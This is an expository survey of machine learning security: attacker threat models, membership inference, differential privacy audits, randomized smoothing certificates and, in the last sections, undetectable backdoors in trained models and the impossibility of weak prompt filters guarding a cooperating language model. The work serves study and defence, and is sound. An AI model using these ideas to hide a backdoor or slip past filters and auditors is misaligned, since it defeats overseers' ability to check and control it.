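In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues published a position paper titled "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports finding no one who had used gradients in a real attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and that there was no obvious criminal who would want to repeat them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes blind changes, made without any queries, as the most practical attack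 on systems that detect network intrusions.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence, since successful attackers have little reason to publish their methods, and it has little bearing on query attacks that need no gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that its attackers might not compute gradients and assumes they would run much the same search with randomly chosen changes, in which case gradients would mainly save effort.

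For the 2023 paper *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build AI systems. Only 4.1% worked on a system that gave outsiders enough access for open-system evasion, while 34.6% worked on one that gave enough for black-box evasion. The researchers also compared the number of queries outsiders could make with the minimum that published attacks required.

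| Queries | Systems allowing this many | Evasion attacks needing this many | Extraction attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% of participants didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, because most attacks need a number of queries that few systems allow. But matching the rows exaggerates this problem, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is a million or where there is none. Such an attack threatens about 24% of the systems, not 4.8%.

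Seven of the 51 attacks in the table need fewer than 100 queries, which Grosse and colleagues take as a reason to build defences. They found that data sets in industry often have fewer features than those in research. If a logistic model returns its probabilities, an attacker needs fewer queries to steal it when it has fewer features. With 50 features, 51 queries would be enough to recover all its parameters.

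The survey measured what companies permit rather than what attackers do. It also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so its figures are weak evidence about services that sell language model queries to the public.

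## Attackers who test for training data, from 2017

Some attackers want to find out whose records the owner used to train a model, rather than get past the model or copy it. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain illness, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis without seeing the record. Geneticists met this problem before machine learning researchers did. In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that they could detect one person's DNA in a mixture from many people.

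### Guessing the coin

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a security game like those of cryptography:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads it picks a record from the training set, and on tails it draws a new record from the same source.
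3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label.
4. The attacker queries the model, may draw more records from the same source, and guesses how the coin fell.

The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker calls members. The false-positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly calls members. The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

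Training lowers a model's loss on its training records, so the simplest attack labels a record a member if its loss is below some threshold. Against a CIFAR-10 network that classified 92% of new photographs correctly, this attack correctly determined whether a record was a member about 60% of the time, an advantage of 0.2.

In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced a more elaborate black-box attack. The attacker uses data they already have to train several "shadow models" that resemble the target, so they know which records each shadow model was trained on. They then train another network to tell from a shadow model's outputs whether a record was in its training data, and apply that network to the target's outputs.

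### Why the average misleads

When Carlini and colleagues reran both attacks on CIFAR-10, the shadow models hardly improved average accuracy. They also found that the loss attack, despite its 60% accuracy, could reliably identify non-members but not members. Of the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members, as the attack predicted.

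Very different attacks can also have the same average accuracy. Suppose one attack identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both average 50.05% accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Their own attack compares the target's answer with what shadow models do on that particular record. It measures the model's confidence *p* in the correct label, converts it to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and computes

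Λ = (likelihood of this value if the record was in the training data) / (likelihood if it was not).

To estimate the two likelihoods, the attacker trains half of the shadow models with the record and half without it, then fits a bell curve to each group's values. A high Λ indicates a member. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test finds more members at the same false-positive rate, provided the likelihoods are correct.

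For the spam filter, the converted value is the score. Suppose the owner trained the filter on a small collection of mail, and the attacker wants to know whether one odd spam message was in it. Shadow filters trained without the message give it an average score of −2, and those trained with it give it an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The target filter gives it 1.5. That score is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely if the message was in the collection than if it was not. An ordinary lottery offer might score about 10 whether or not the owner trained on it, so its score is no evidence of membership. The loss attack would still rate the lottery offer as more likely than the odd message to have been in the collection, because its loss is lower.

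The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The third attack, by Long and colleagues, makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

| Attack | Correct guesses | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Unusual records only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

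The likelihood-ratio attack has only slightly higher average accuracy than Shokri's, but at a 0.1% false-positive rate it finds 28 times as many members of the training set. It needed 256 shadow models, though each took only six minutes to train and the same models were used for every photograph. A version that uses less computation and never trains on the record being tested found at most a fifth fewer members.

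A false-positive rate of 0.1% can still be too high when members are rare. Suppose an attacker tests a million people, of whom 1,000 are in the training data. At the rates in the table, the attacker correctly names 84 members and wrongly names about 1,000 other people. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the likelihood-ratio attack found 2.2% of members, which in this example would mean 22 correct names and about 10 wrong ones.

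*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) proposes a test that compares the record with many other records, one pair at a time. However, *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes the likelihood-ratio attack as the state of the art when the attacker has enough shadow models.

### A promise about one record

A defence that stops known tests may fail against new ones. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy, a guarantee against every possible test. It assumes that the attacker knows every record except one, and limits what the attacker can learn about that one.

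Suppose a clinic announces that 57 of its patients have a certain illness. An attacker who knows every patient's diagnosis except Alice's, and counts 56 cases among them, can infer that Alice is ill. The clinic can prevent this by adding a random number *z* to the count, chosen with a probability density proportional to e^(−|*z*|). If it then announces 58.3, *z* must be 1.3 if Alice is ill and 2.3 if she is not. The corresponding densities are proportional to e^(−1.3) and e^(−2.3), so the result is e, or about 2.7, times as likely if she is ill. Whatever number the clinic announces, it is at most e times as likely in one case as in the other, however much the attacker knows or computes.

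In general, a training algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The clinic's noise gives ε = 1 and δ = 0. In machine learning, δ is usually a small allowance for failure, such as 10⁻⁵.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *D*′ contain the record and *D* lack it, and let *S* be all the trained models that lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR):

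TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The same argument for models that lead the attacker to answer "non-member" gives a second limit, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. The table combines the two limits, with δ small enough to ignore.

| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% false positives | Highest advantage at any false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.96 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.995 |
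| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 |

At ε = 1, an attacker who wants few false positives can do little better than guess. At ε = 8, the first limit on the true-positive rate is 298%, so it has no effect, and the second limit is 99.97%.

Cryptographers require an attacker's advantage to be negligible, but differential privacy permits an advantage of 0.46 even at ε = 1. This limit can't be made much lower without making the model useless. If ε and δ were both 0, changing one record would never affect the result. Changing all the records one after another would then have no effect either, so the model could learn nothing from its data.

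### Training with noise

The usual way to train a neural network under this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, the algorithm computes a separate gradient for each record in a random batch and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit to that limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). It then averages the gradients, adds noise drawn from a bell curve, and updates the parameters. Shortening the gradients limits how much one record can change the model, and the noise hides a change of that size.

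Each training step loses some privacy, measured by ε. Simply adding the ε of every step gives totals above 10,000 for accurate networks. Since 2016, researchers have found tighter ways to bound the total and have proved values below 10 for the same algorithm.

Small values of ε still greatly reduce accuracy. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that the best CIFAR-10 accuracy in a 2022 comparison was only 60% at ε of about 1. Accuracy above 80% required ε of about 8, while networks trained without privacy exceed 99%. Developers who want accurate models have therefore often accepted a large ε and hoped that the real protection was stronger than the proof guaranteed. One group of researchers argued that a language model with a proved ε of 100,000 might be safe in practice.

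### Running the bound backwards

An audit tests that hope. If an algorithm satisfies the definition, no attacker can exceed the limit on the true-positive rate, so the rates that an attack achieves show how small ε could possibly be:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the usual auditing procedure. The auditor chooses a data set and a test record, called a canary, and flips a coin to decide whether to include the canary. The algorithm then trains a model, and the attacker scores how likely the canary is to have been included. After many repetitions, the auditor computes the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates and converts them into a lower bound on ε. For example, a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% imply that ε is at least ln 50, about 3.9.

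The auditor also has to allow for chance in the measured rates. With 1,000 models of each kind, rates of 5% and 0.1% mean 50 correct detections and one false alarm. At 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be as low as 3.7% and the true false alarm rate as high as 0.56%, which reduces the bound from 3.9 to about 1.9. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) makes a similar allowance, but also calculates a bound from the attacker's "non-member" answers and keeps the higher of the two bounds.

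An audit can disprove a claimed ε but never confirm it. If the measured ε exceeds the proved one, either the proof or the program is wrong, unless the result is due to chance. Programming errors are common because a network still trains normally when its code clips gradients incorrectly or reuses random numbers.

### Six attackers against one algorithm

Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, used audits to test which of the attacker's powers matter. The proof for DP-SGD holds against an attacker who sees the model after every training step, inserts gradients directly and chooses all the other data. Most real attackers can do none of this. The researchers began with an attacker who could only query the finished model, then added powers one at a time. They ran the audits on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and Purchase, a collection of shopping records.

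| What the attacker can do | Measured ε | Proved ε |
|---|---|---|
| Query the finished model about a randomly chosen record | 0.31 (CIFAR-10) | 4 |
| Design the record | Higher on all three data sets | – |
| See the model after every step | 0.25 (Purchase) | 2 |
| Replace the record at every step | 0.37 (Purchase) | 2 |
| Insert a gradient directly | 0.3 | 1 |
| Choose the rest of the data too | 3.6 | 4 |

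The rows use different data sets and proved values, so the measured figures can't all be compared directly. Within each data set, designing the record clearly helped the attacker, but seeing every intermediate model helped only slightly. Attackers made better use of those models when they replaced the record at every step, and inserting gradients worked better still.

The last attacker removes almost everything that could hide the inserted gradient. It chooses data that the untrained network already labels perfectly, so the other records have no gradients, and sets the learning rate to zero so that the noise cannot change the network. Nobody would train a useful model this way, but the proof has to cover this case. The paper calls the improvement from this final step significant in one place and marginal in another.

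With all these powers, the attacker came so close to the proved ε that Nasr and colleagues saw no room for a better general proof. Proving a smaller ε would require a different algorithm or an assumption that limits the attacker. The researchers thought the most promising assumption was that attackers can insert records but not gradients. That assumption would not hold in federated learning, where participants train on their own devices and send in gradients.

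The first attacker's low ε of 0.31 partly reflects the number of trials. The attack had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which would give an ε of 2.1 without an allowance for chance. With 1,000 trials, even a perfect attack could not have shown an ε above 5.6.

### Closer to the proof

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) greatly reduced the number of trials by using the auditor's knowledge of the algorithm. Because DP-SGD adds noise from a bell curve, an auditor can estimate how often rare results occur from how often common ones do. In one comparison, the general method needed 100 million observations to come close to the proved value, while the new one needed about 1,000. An auditor who sees every training step gets observations from each one, so two training runs are enough. The measured values then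 nearly matched the proved ones on ordinary data sets, not only on the artificial data used in 2021.

The assumption about the noise greatly affects the result. Two bell curves that produce a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% have centres 1.45 standard deviations apart. With δ = 10⁻⁵, that separation corresponds to an ε of about 6.7 instead of 3.9.

Attackers who saw only the finished model still measured a much lower ε. When the proved ε was 8, the best such audits had measured about 2 on handwritten digits and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, improved on this by also letting the attacker choose the starting parameters, which the proof allows. The two researchers first trained the network on similar data, so that ordinary records produced small gradients and a blank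 test image stood out.

| Data | Measured ε, random start | Measured ε, chosen start |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

The proved ε was 10 in every case. With only 1,000 training records, the chosen starting parameters raised the measured values to 7.21 and 6.95. When the researchers trained only a network's last layer, the measured value exceeded 8.

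These results rely on the bell-curve assumption. The audits of fully trained networks used 100 models of each kind. With the general method, even a perfect attack on that many models could show an ε of only about 3.3. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also processed all the data at every step, whereas DP-SGD normally uses random batches. They leave open whether an audit with random batches could come as close.

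Their "black-box" attacker also has more access than the name suggests. It receives the finished model's parameters, although the test uses only the loss on one image, which anyone could calculate from the confidence scores that many services return. It chooses the starting parameters too, a much larger privilege that an ordinary customer does not have. However, a company that starts from a public model may be using parameters that an attacker prepared.

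### One training run, and language models

Training hundreds of models is impractical when one costs millions of dollars. Since 2023, some auditors have instead used a single run, tossing a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it, and counted how many tosses the attacker guesses correctly. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves this method by adding up the evidence about each canary throughout training.

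One-run audits can still miss most of the leakage that the proved ε permits. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports audited ε values of only 0.72 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10, against a proved ε of 10, for two carefully designed sets of canaries. The results varied widely from run to run and were close to zero at a proved ε of 1. Many canaries in one model can also interfere with one another.

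The computation required is also a problem for language models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that estimating an attack's success at low false-positive rates in the standard game often requires training too many models. Tests that use less computation but don't adjust for the difficulty of each text have the same weakness as the loss attack. They mostly detect non-members, because a simple text that was not in the training data can look like a difficult one that was.

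Carlini and colleagues ran the full likelihood-ratio attack on a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 passes over half a million sentences. The attack identified 1.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 8.4% on CIFAR-10. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues found that existing tests mostly did little better than guessing against larger language models. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained shadow models for language models with up to a billion parameters and did modestly better than guessing, so some of the earlier failure was due to weak tests. None of these experiments measured an ε that could be compared with a proved one.

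### Real protection or weak attacks?

A low measured ε can mean that limited access protects the data, or that nobody has yet found the right attack. On CIFAR-10, the measured ε rose from 0.69 to 4.96 with the same data and the same algorithm. The earlier figure may still be correct for an attacker who cannot choose the starting parameters.

There is some reason to think part of the gap is real. Researchers have proved that hiding the intermediate models gives better privacy for convex models, whose loss has a single valley. Larger data sets also lowered the measured values, perhaps because the other records' gradients help to hide the canary. But neural networks are not convex, and Annamalai and De Cristofaro cite a proof that hiding the intermediate models gives no additional protection for some non-convex losses. A proof of better privacy for real networks would have to use a property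 that those losses lack, and nobody has identified a sufficient one.

Modi and colleagues showed that a defender can easily widen the gap between the proved ε and the ε measured by an audit. They added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly discards the records with the largest gradients, up to a tenth of the training set in total, and proved that this leaves the guaranteed ε unchanged. At a proved ε of 10, the filter lowered the result of one standard audit on handwritten digits from 3.46 to 0, because it removed the canaries before the network could memorise them. Accuracy on new digits fell by less than one percentage point.

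They then attacked their own filter with canaries designed to survive it, but on average the filter caught every version by the 17th of 100 passes through the data. An attacker who could insert gradients did much better by adding 500 in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the first group and exposed the second, which raised the measured ε from 4.43 to 27.26. This exceeds the proved value of 10 because it measures the privacy of the whole group, while the proof covers only a single record. The researchers could not reproduce the attack with real records because they could not control the size of the resulting gradients.

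An earlier defence, HAMP, hid the model's confidence but left its labels unchanged, and it had failed against a less powerful attacker. A label-only attack found 28.5% of the mislabelled test records at a 0.1% false positive rate. Label-only evasion attacks get around hidden scores in much the same way. Against Modi and colleagues' filter, the same attack found 0.95% of the records. This is better evidence for the filter than a low score on older tests, but Modi and colleagues accept that stronger audits might raise its measured ε.

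Until then, the answer depends partly on what the owner can enforce. A company that computes its own gradients and never publishes intermediate models has ruled out the attackers who measured the highest values. But if it starts training from parameters downloaded from a stranger, it may have let an attacker choose them, which is the one power that raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 0.69 to 4.96.

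## Proofs about learned models and their limits, from 2018

Differential privacy limits how much one training record can change a model. Similarly, a certificate proves that no change to a particular input within a stated budget can alter the model's answer.

The spam filter already has a certificate, the bound of 5*d* from the first section, which rules out any escape from (4, 2) shorter than 2. This holds whether the spammer has the parameters or only sends queries, and however fast the spammer's computer is, because the bound covers every message within that distance, whatever search method the spammer uses. Unlike most proofs in cryptography, it needs no hardness assumption. But a certificate doesn't show that the filter's answer is right, since a filter that flags all mail has an unlimited certificate for every message.

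The 5 in this bound is the filter's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, give the general rule that if a classifier's score is *f*(*x*) and its constant is at most *K*, no change shorter than |*f*(*x*)|/*K* can alter its answer. Multiplying the constants of a neural network's layers gives a valid *K*, but usually one that is far too large. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, *K* is 1,024, and a score of 10 certifies a radius of less than 0.01. The true safe distance may be much larger, because a layer may shrink the changes that the previous layer doubled.

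Other programs check every possible change exactly. As of 2019, none worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a new classifier, *g*, from the answers of any classifier *f*, without analysing the network. To classify an input, *g* makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, runs the copies through *f*, and returns the most common answer. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for this method using inequalities from differential privacy, but their certified radius was much smaller than necessary.

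Suppose there are two classes, and *f* gives the majority answer on a share *p* of the noisy copies. Then no change shorter than

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer of *g*. Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2. The proof looks for the *f* that would serve the defender worst:

1. The attacker moves the input *x* a distance *d* in some direction. Let *t* be how far a noisy copy lies from *x* in that direction. Before the move, *t* is centred on 0, and afterwards on *d*. Nothing else about the copies changes.
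2. All the defender knows about *f* is that it gives the majority answer on a share *p* of the copies of *x*. The worst *f* gives that answer in the places where the fewest copies will land after the move.
3. Those are the places with the smallest *t*, by the Neyman–Pearson argument behind the likelihood-ratio attack on training data. The worst *f* therefore gives the majority answer exactly when *t* is at most σΦ⁻¹(*p*).
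4. After the move, this *f* gives that answer on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ) of the copies. The share stays above one half as long as *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), and every other *f* with the same *p* does at least as well.

With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the runner-up's share *q* and becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)). Cohen and colleagues proved that these shares alone cannot certify a larger radius, because the worst *f* with those shares could be the actual classifier.

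For the spam filter, noise with σ = 1 changes the score of (4, 2) by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. The filter delivers a noisy copy only if the noise lowers the score by 10 or more, which is two standard deviations. It therefore flags 97.7% of the copies, and the certified radius is 1 × Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2, exactly the distance that the open-system attacker calculated from the parameters. Doubling the noise lowers the flagged share to 84.1% but leaves the radius at 2. The radius matches the attacker's distance because the worst *f* in the proof has a straight boundary at right angles to the move, and so does the filter when the spammer moves straight against the gradient.

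Smoothing also works when a model has no useful gradient. Rounding both features to whole numbers hid the filter's gradient, but a change of only 1.59 still evaded the filter. If the owner adds noise with σ = 1 before the rounding and takes the majority verdict, the filter flags 96.1% of the noisy copies of (4, 2). This certifies a radius of 1.76, so the smoothed filter provably withstands the change of 1.59 that evades the unsmoothed filter.

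The radius depends only on how often *f* gives each answer under noise, so the method applies to any classifier without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out. A tester who can only query *f* can therefore produce a guarantee against attackers who know every parameter. However, the guarantee covers *g*, so the owner must deploy *g* instead of *f*.

### Counting votes

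Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and 100,000 more to estimate its share, then used a lower limit on *p* that holds with 99.9% confidence. For the spam filter, this would typically certify a radius of about 1.97 instead of 2. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies.

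An unlucky sample of noise can also make a certificate wrong, with a probability of up to 0.1%, so certifying a million images can be expected to produce up to a thousand false certificates.

In daily use, the owner can take a much smaller vote. With 100 copies, each prediction for a photograph took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close for the system to answer 12% of the time. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit these abstentions, because a change just inside the certified radius can bring the vote so close to even that the system keeps abstaining. The certificate therefore protects the integrity of the answers but not their availability. It also holds only if the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance, since an attacker who did could design a change to fool the particular copies that the system will use.

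### Results on photographs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from a small chance of sampling error, whereas accuracy under attack can only overstate robust accuracy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

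Their network had learned to classify noisy photographs directly. Many later systems first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The proof still applies because it assumes nothing about *f*, so the cleaning can count as part of *f*. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the cleaner's most damaging mistakes. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to clean and classify in one step. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, chose a suitable amount of noise for each image.

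| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Lei and colleagues, 2025 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.0% | 74% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 51.2% | 64% | 48.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 32.6% | 40% | 17.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | – | 29% | – |

The improvement since 2019 is large, but the 2025 columns are hard to compare with one another. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, so chance could move their figures by about nine percentage points. All three teams also tested the same 2022 diffusion method without further training, and it certified 41.4%, 52.4% and 54% of photographs at a radius of 1.

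Most columns also combine several systems, each with the amount of noise that suits a particular radius. Adding little noise leaves the photographs easy to recognise but can't certify large radii. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 1.6. In tests by Sun and colleagues, such a system certified 34.8% of photographs at a radius of 1.5 and none at 2. Raising σ to 1 certified 24% at 2, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 74.4% to 56%. Sun and colleagues' single system comes closer to combining high accuracy with large certified radii. It uses a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level. Because an attacker might try to make it choose the wrong level, the choice has its own certificate, and the system's certified radius is the smaller of the two.

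All these distances are small. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by 255 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or a thousand pixels by 8. The same change spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 photograph would alter each by less than 1. Researchers commonly test CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 8 per colour value. On a 224 × 224 photograph, that limit would allow a change of length 12, four times the largest radius in the table. Cropping or tinting a picture usually moves it farther still. The spammer who pads (4, 2) with harmless text moves it 2.24, just outside the filter's certificate.

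### The price of a certificate

Certifying one photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs at that rate would take over 1,500 processor-hours. One of the diffusion methods that Lei and colleagues tested took 52 minutes for a single photograph. Their own network could certify one in 6 seconds with 10,000 copies, and certified 45.2% of photographs at a radius of 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation and reports a speed-up of nearly ten times.

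Park and colleagues went further by training a second network to predict the vote in one pass. They measured its errors on separate images and subtracted a safety margin from its predictions. The guarantee holds with high probability for an image drawn at random from the same source. It no longer applies if the system computes the certificate after an attacker has altered the image, because the altered image isn't a random draw. The method therefore gives up part of what made certificates attractive.

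Networks with a small Lipschitz constant can be certified without adding noise. Their layers are designed to act like rotations, which preserve the distances between inputs, so multiplying the layers' constants gives 1 instead of 1,024. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such designs, whose certificates take a single pass through the network and have no sampling error. Most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters and did badly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained versions with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to eight percentage points over earlier networks of this type.

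### Models that hide a secret from their auditor

So far the owner has trusted whoever trained the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets anyone holding it get whatever answer they want by slightly altering an application. The bank would like to check for such a backdoor before using the classifier.

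Their definition of "undetectable" amounts to a security game:

1. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads it trains a model honestly with the agreed algorithm, and on tails it uses the dishonest company's procedure.
2. A black-box auditor may query the model. An open-system auditor receives its full description, including the parameters and the training data.
3. The auditor guesses how the coin fell.

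The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage. Most security games limit the attacker's computing power, but this one limits the defender's, so the hardness assumptions that normally protect honest users protect the dishonest company instead.

| Auditor's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
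| Full description | Classifiers trained on random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| Full description | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network is hard |
| Full description | Any neural network that its developer obfuscates before release | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

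Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, without the key, no efficient black-box auditor can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This is a stronger guarantee than the definition requires. The bank therefore cannot detect the alteration by testing the model's accuracy, however many test cases it collects.

Their open-system results cover much simpler models. Random Fourier features are fixed, randomly chosen wave functions of the input, and training only sets their weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, September 2026) reported small, working backdoored models that standard statistical tests could not distinguish from clean ones, but it did not show that the underlying problem is hard at those sizes.

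The last row comes from *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024). Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that, given two equivalent programs of the same size and a scrambled version of one, nobody can efficiently tell which one was scrambled. The proof requires honest developers to scramble their models too, because otherwise the scrambling itself would identify the backdoored model. Honest developers might do this to protect trade secrets or training data.

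### Can a certificate expose the secret?

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a major obstacle to certifying robustness. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in the output of a training algorithm that always produces perfectly robust classifiers, no efficient test could tell the backdoored classifier from the robust one. Yet for every input, some small change would fool the backdoored classifier. An auditor who approved the robust classifier would also have to approve the backdoored one.

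The same argument shows that if a model is easy to certify, nobody can hide a backdoor in it that works within the certified distance. Suppose an efficient method certifies honest models of some kind at a radius of 1 on a tenth of all inputs. It could never issue such a certificate for a model in which every input has a successful change of length less than 1, so the auditor could tell the two apart by trying the method on some test inputs. The spam filter is easy to certify, and designers of networks with small Lipschitz constants are trying to produce more such models. The obstacle remains for models whose robustness nobody can certify efficiently.

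A bank that cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version of smoothing for this purpose, since random noise can mask a small deliberate change, but the bank has to know how large that change may be. A company that knows how much noise the bank will add can plan for a larger change, and enough noise to counter that larger change might make the classifier useless on honest applications.

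The bank could instead demand a proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm correctly, with random numbers that the company did not choose. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only if the bank can specify the algorithm, and a bank that hires outside experts often can't. Training the delivered model a little further takes less work, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors survive it.

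### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Another way to use an untrusted model is to put a filter in front of it. The filter blocks prompts, the texts that users send to a language model, if they would lead to harmful answers. It normally has less computing power than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that if the filter had as much, the owner could use its technology in place of the model, and would still have to establish that the filter itself was safe.

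Ball and colleagues proved that no such filter can work for every model. Take any program that generates harmless prompts, provided that it produces a wide enough variety of them. Then there exist a language model and a second prompt generator, about as fast as the first, with two properties:

- The second generator's prompts can make the model produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the second generator's prompts from the harmless ones.

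The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. The filter's designers may query the model during development, but the finished filter doesn't have full access to the model's parameters.

If the model cooperates with malicious users, polynomial-time filters fail even when they run longer than the model. The proof relies only on standard assumptions, such as the existence of public-key encryption.

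Filtering the answers instead of the prompts avoids some of these problems. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise. They prove a separate impossibility result for cases where harm is hard to judge, such as when a business plan's bad effects appear only after someone carries it out. But in that proof they choose the standard of harm along with the model, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it.

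### How far the theorems reach

The black-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to ordinary trained networks of any size. It means that an auditor can't rely on queries alone to establish that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor. It doesn't show that an auditor who examines the parameters would miss the backdoor.

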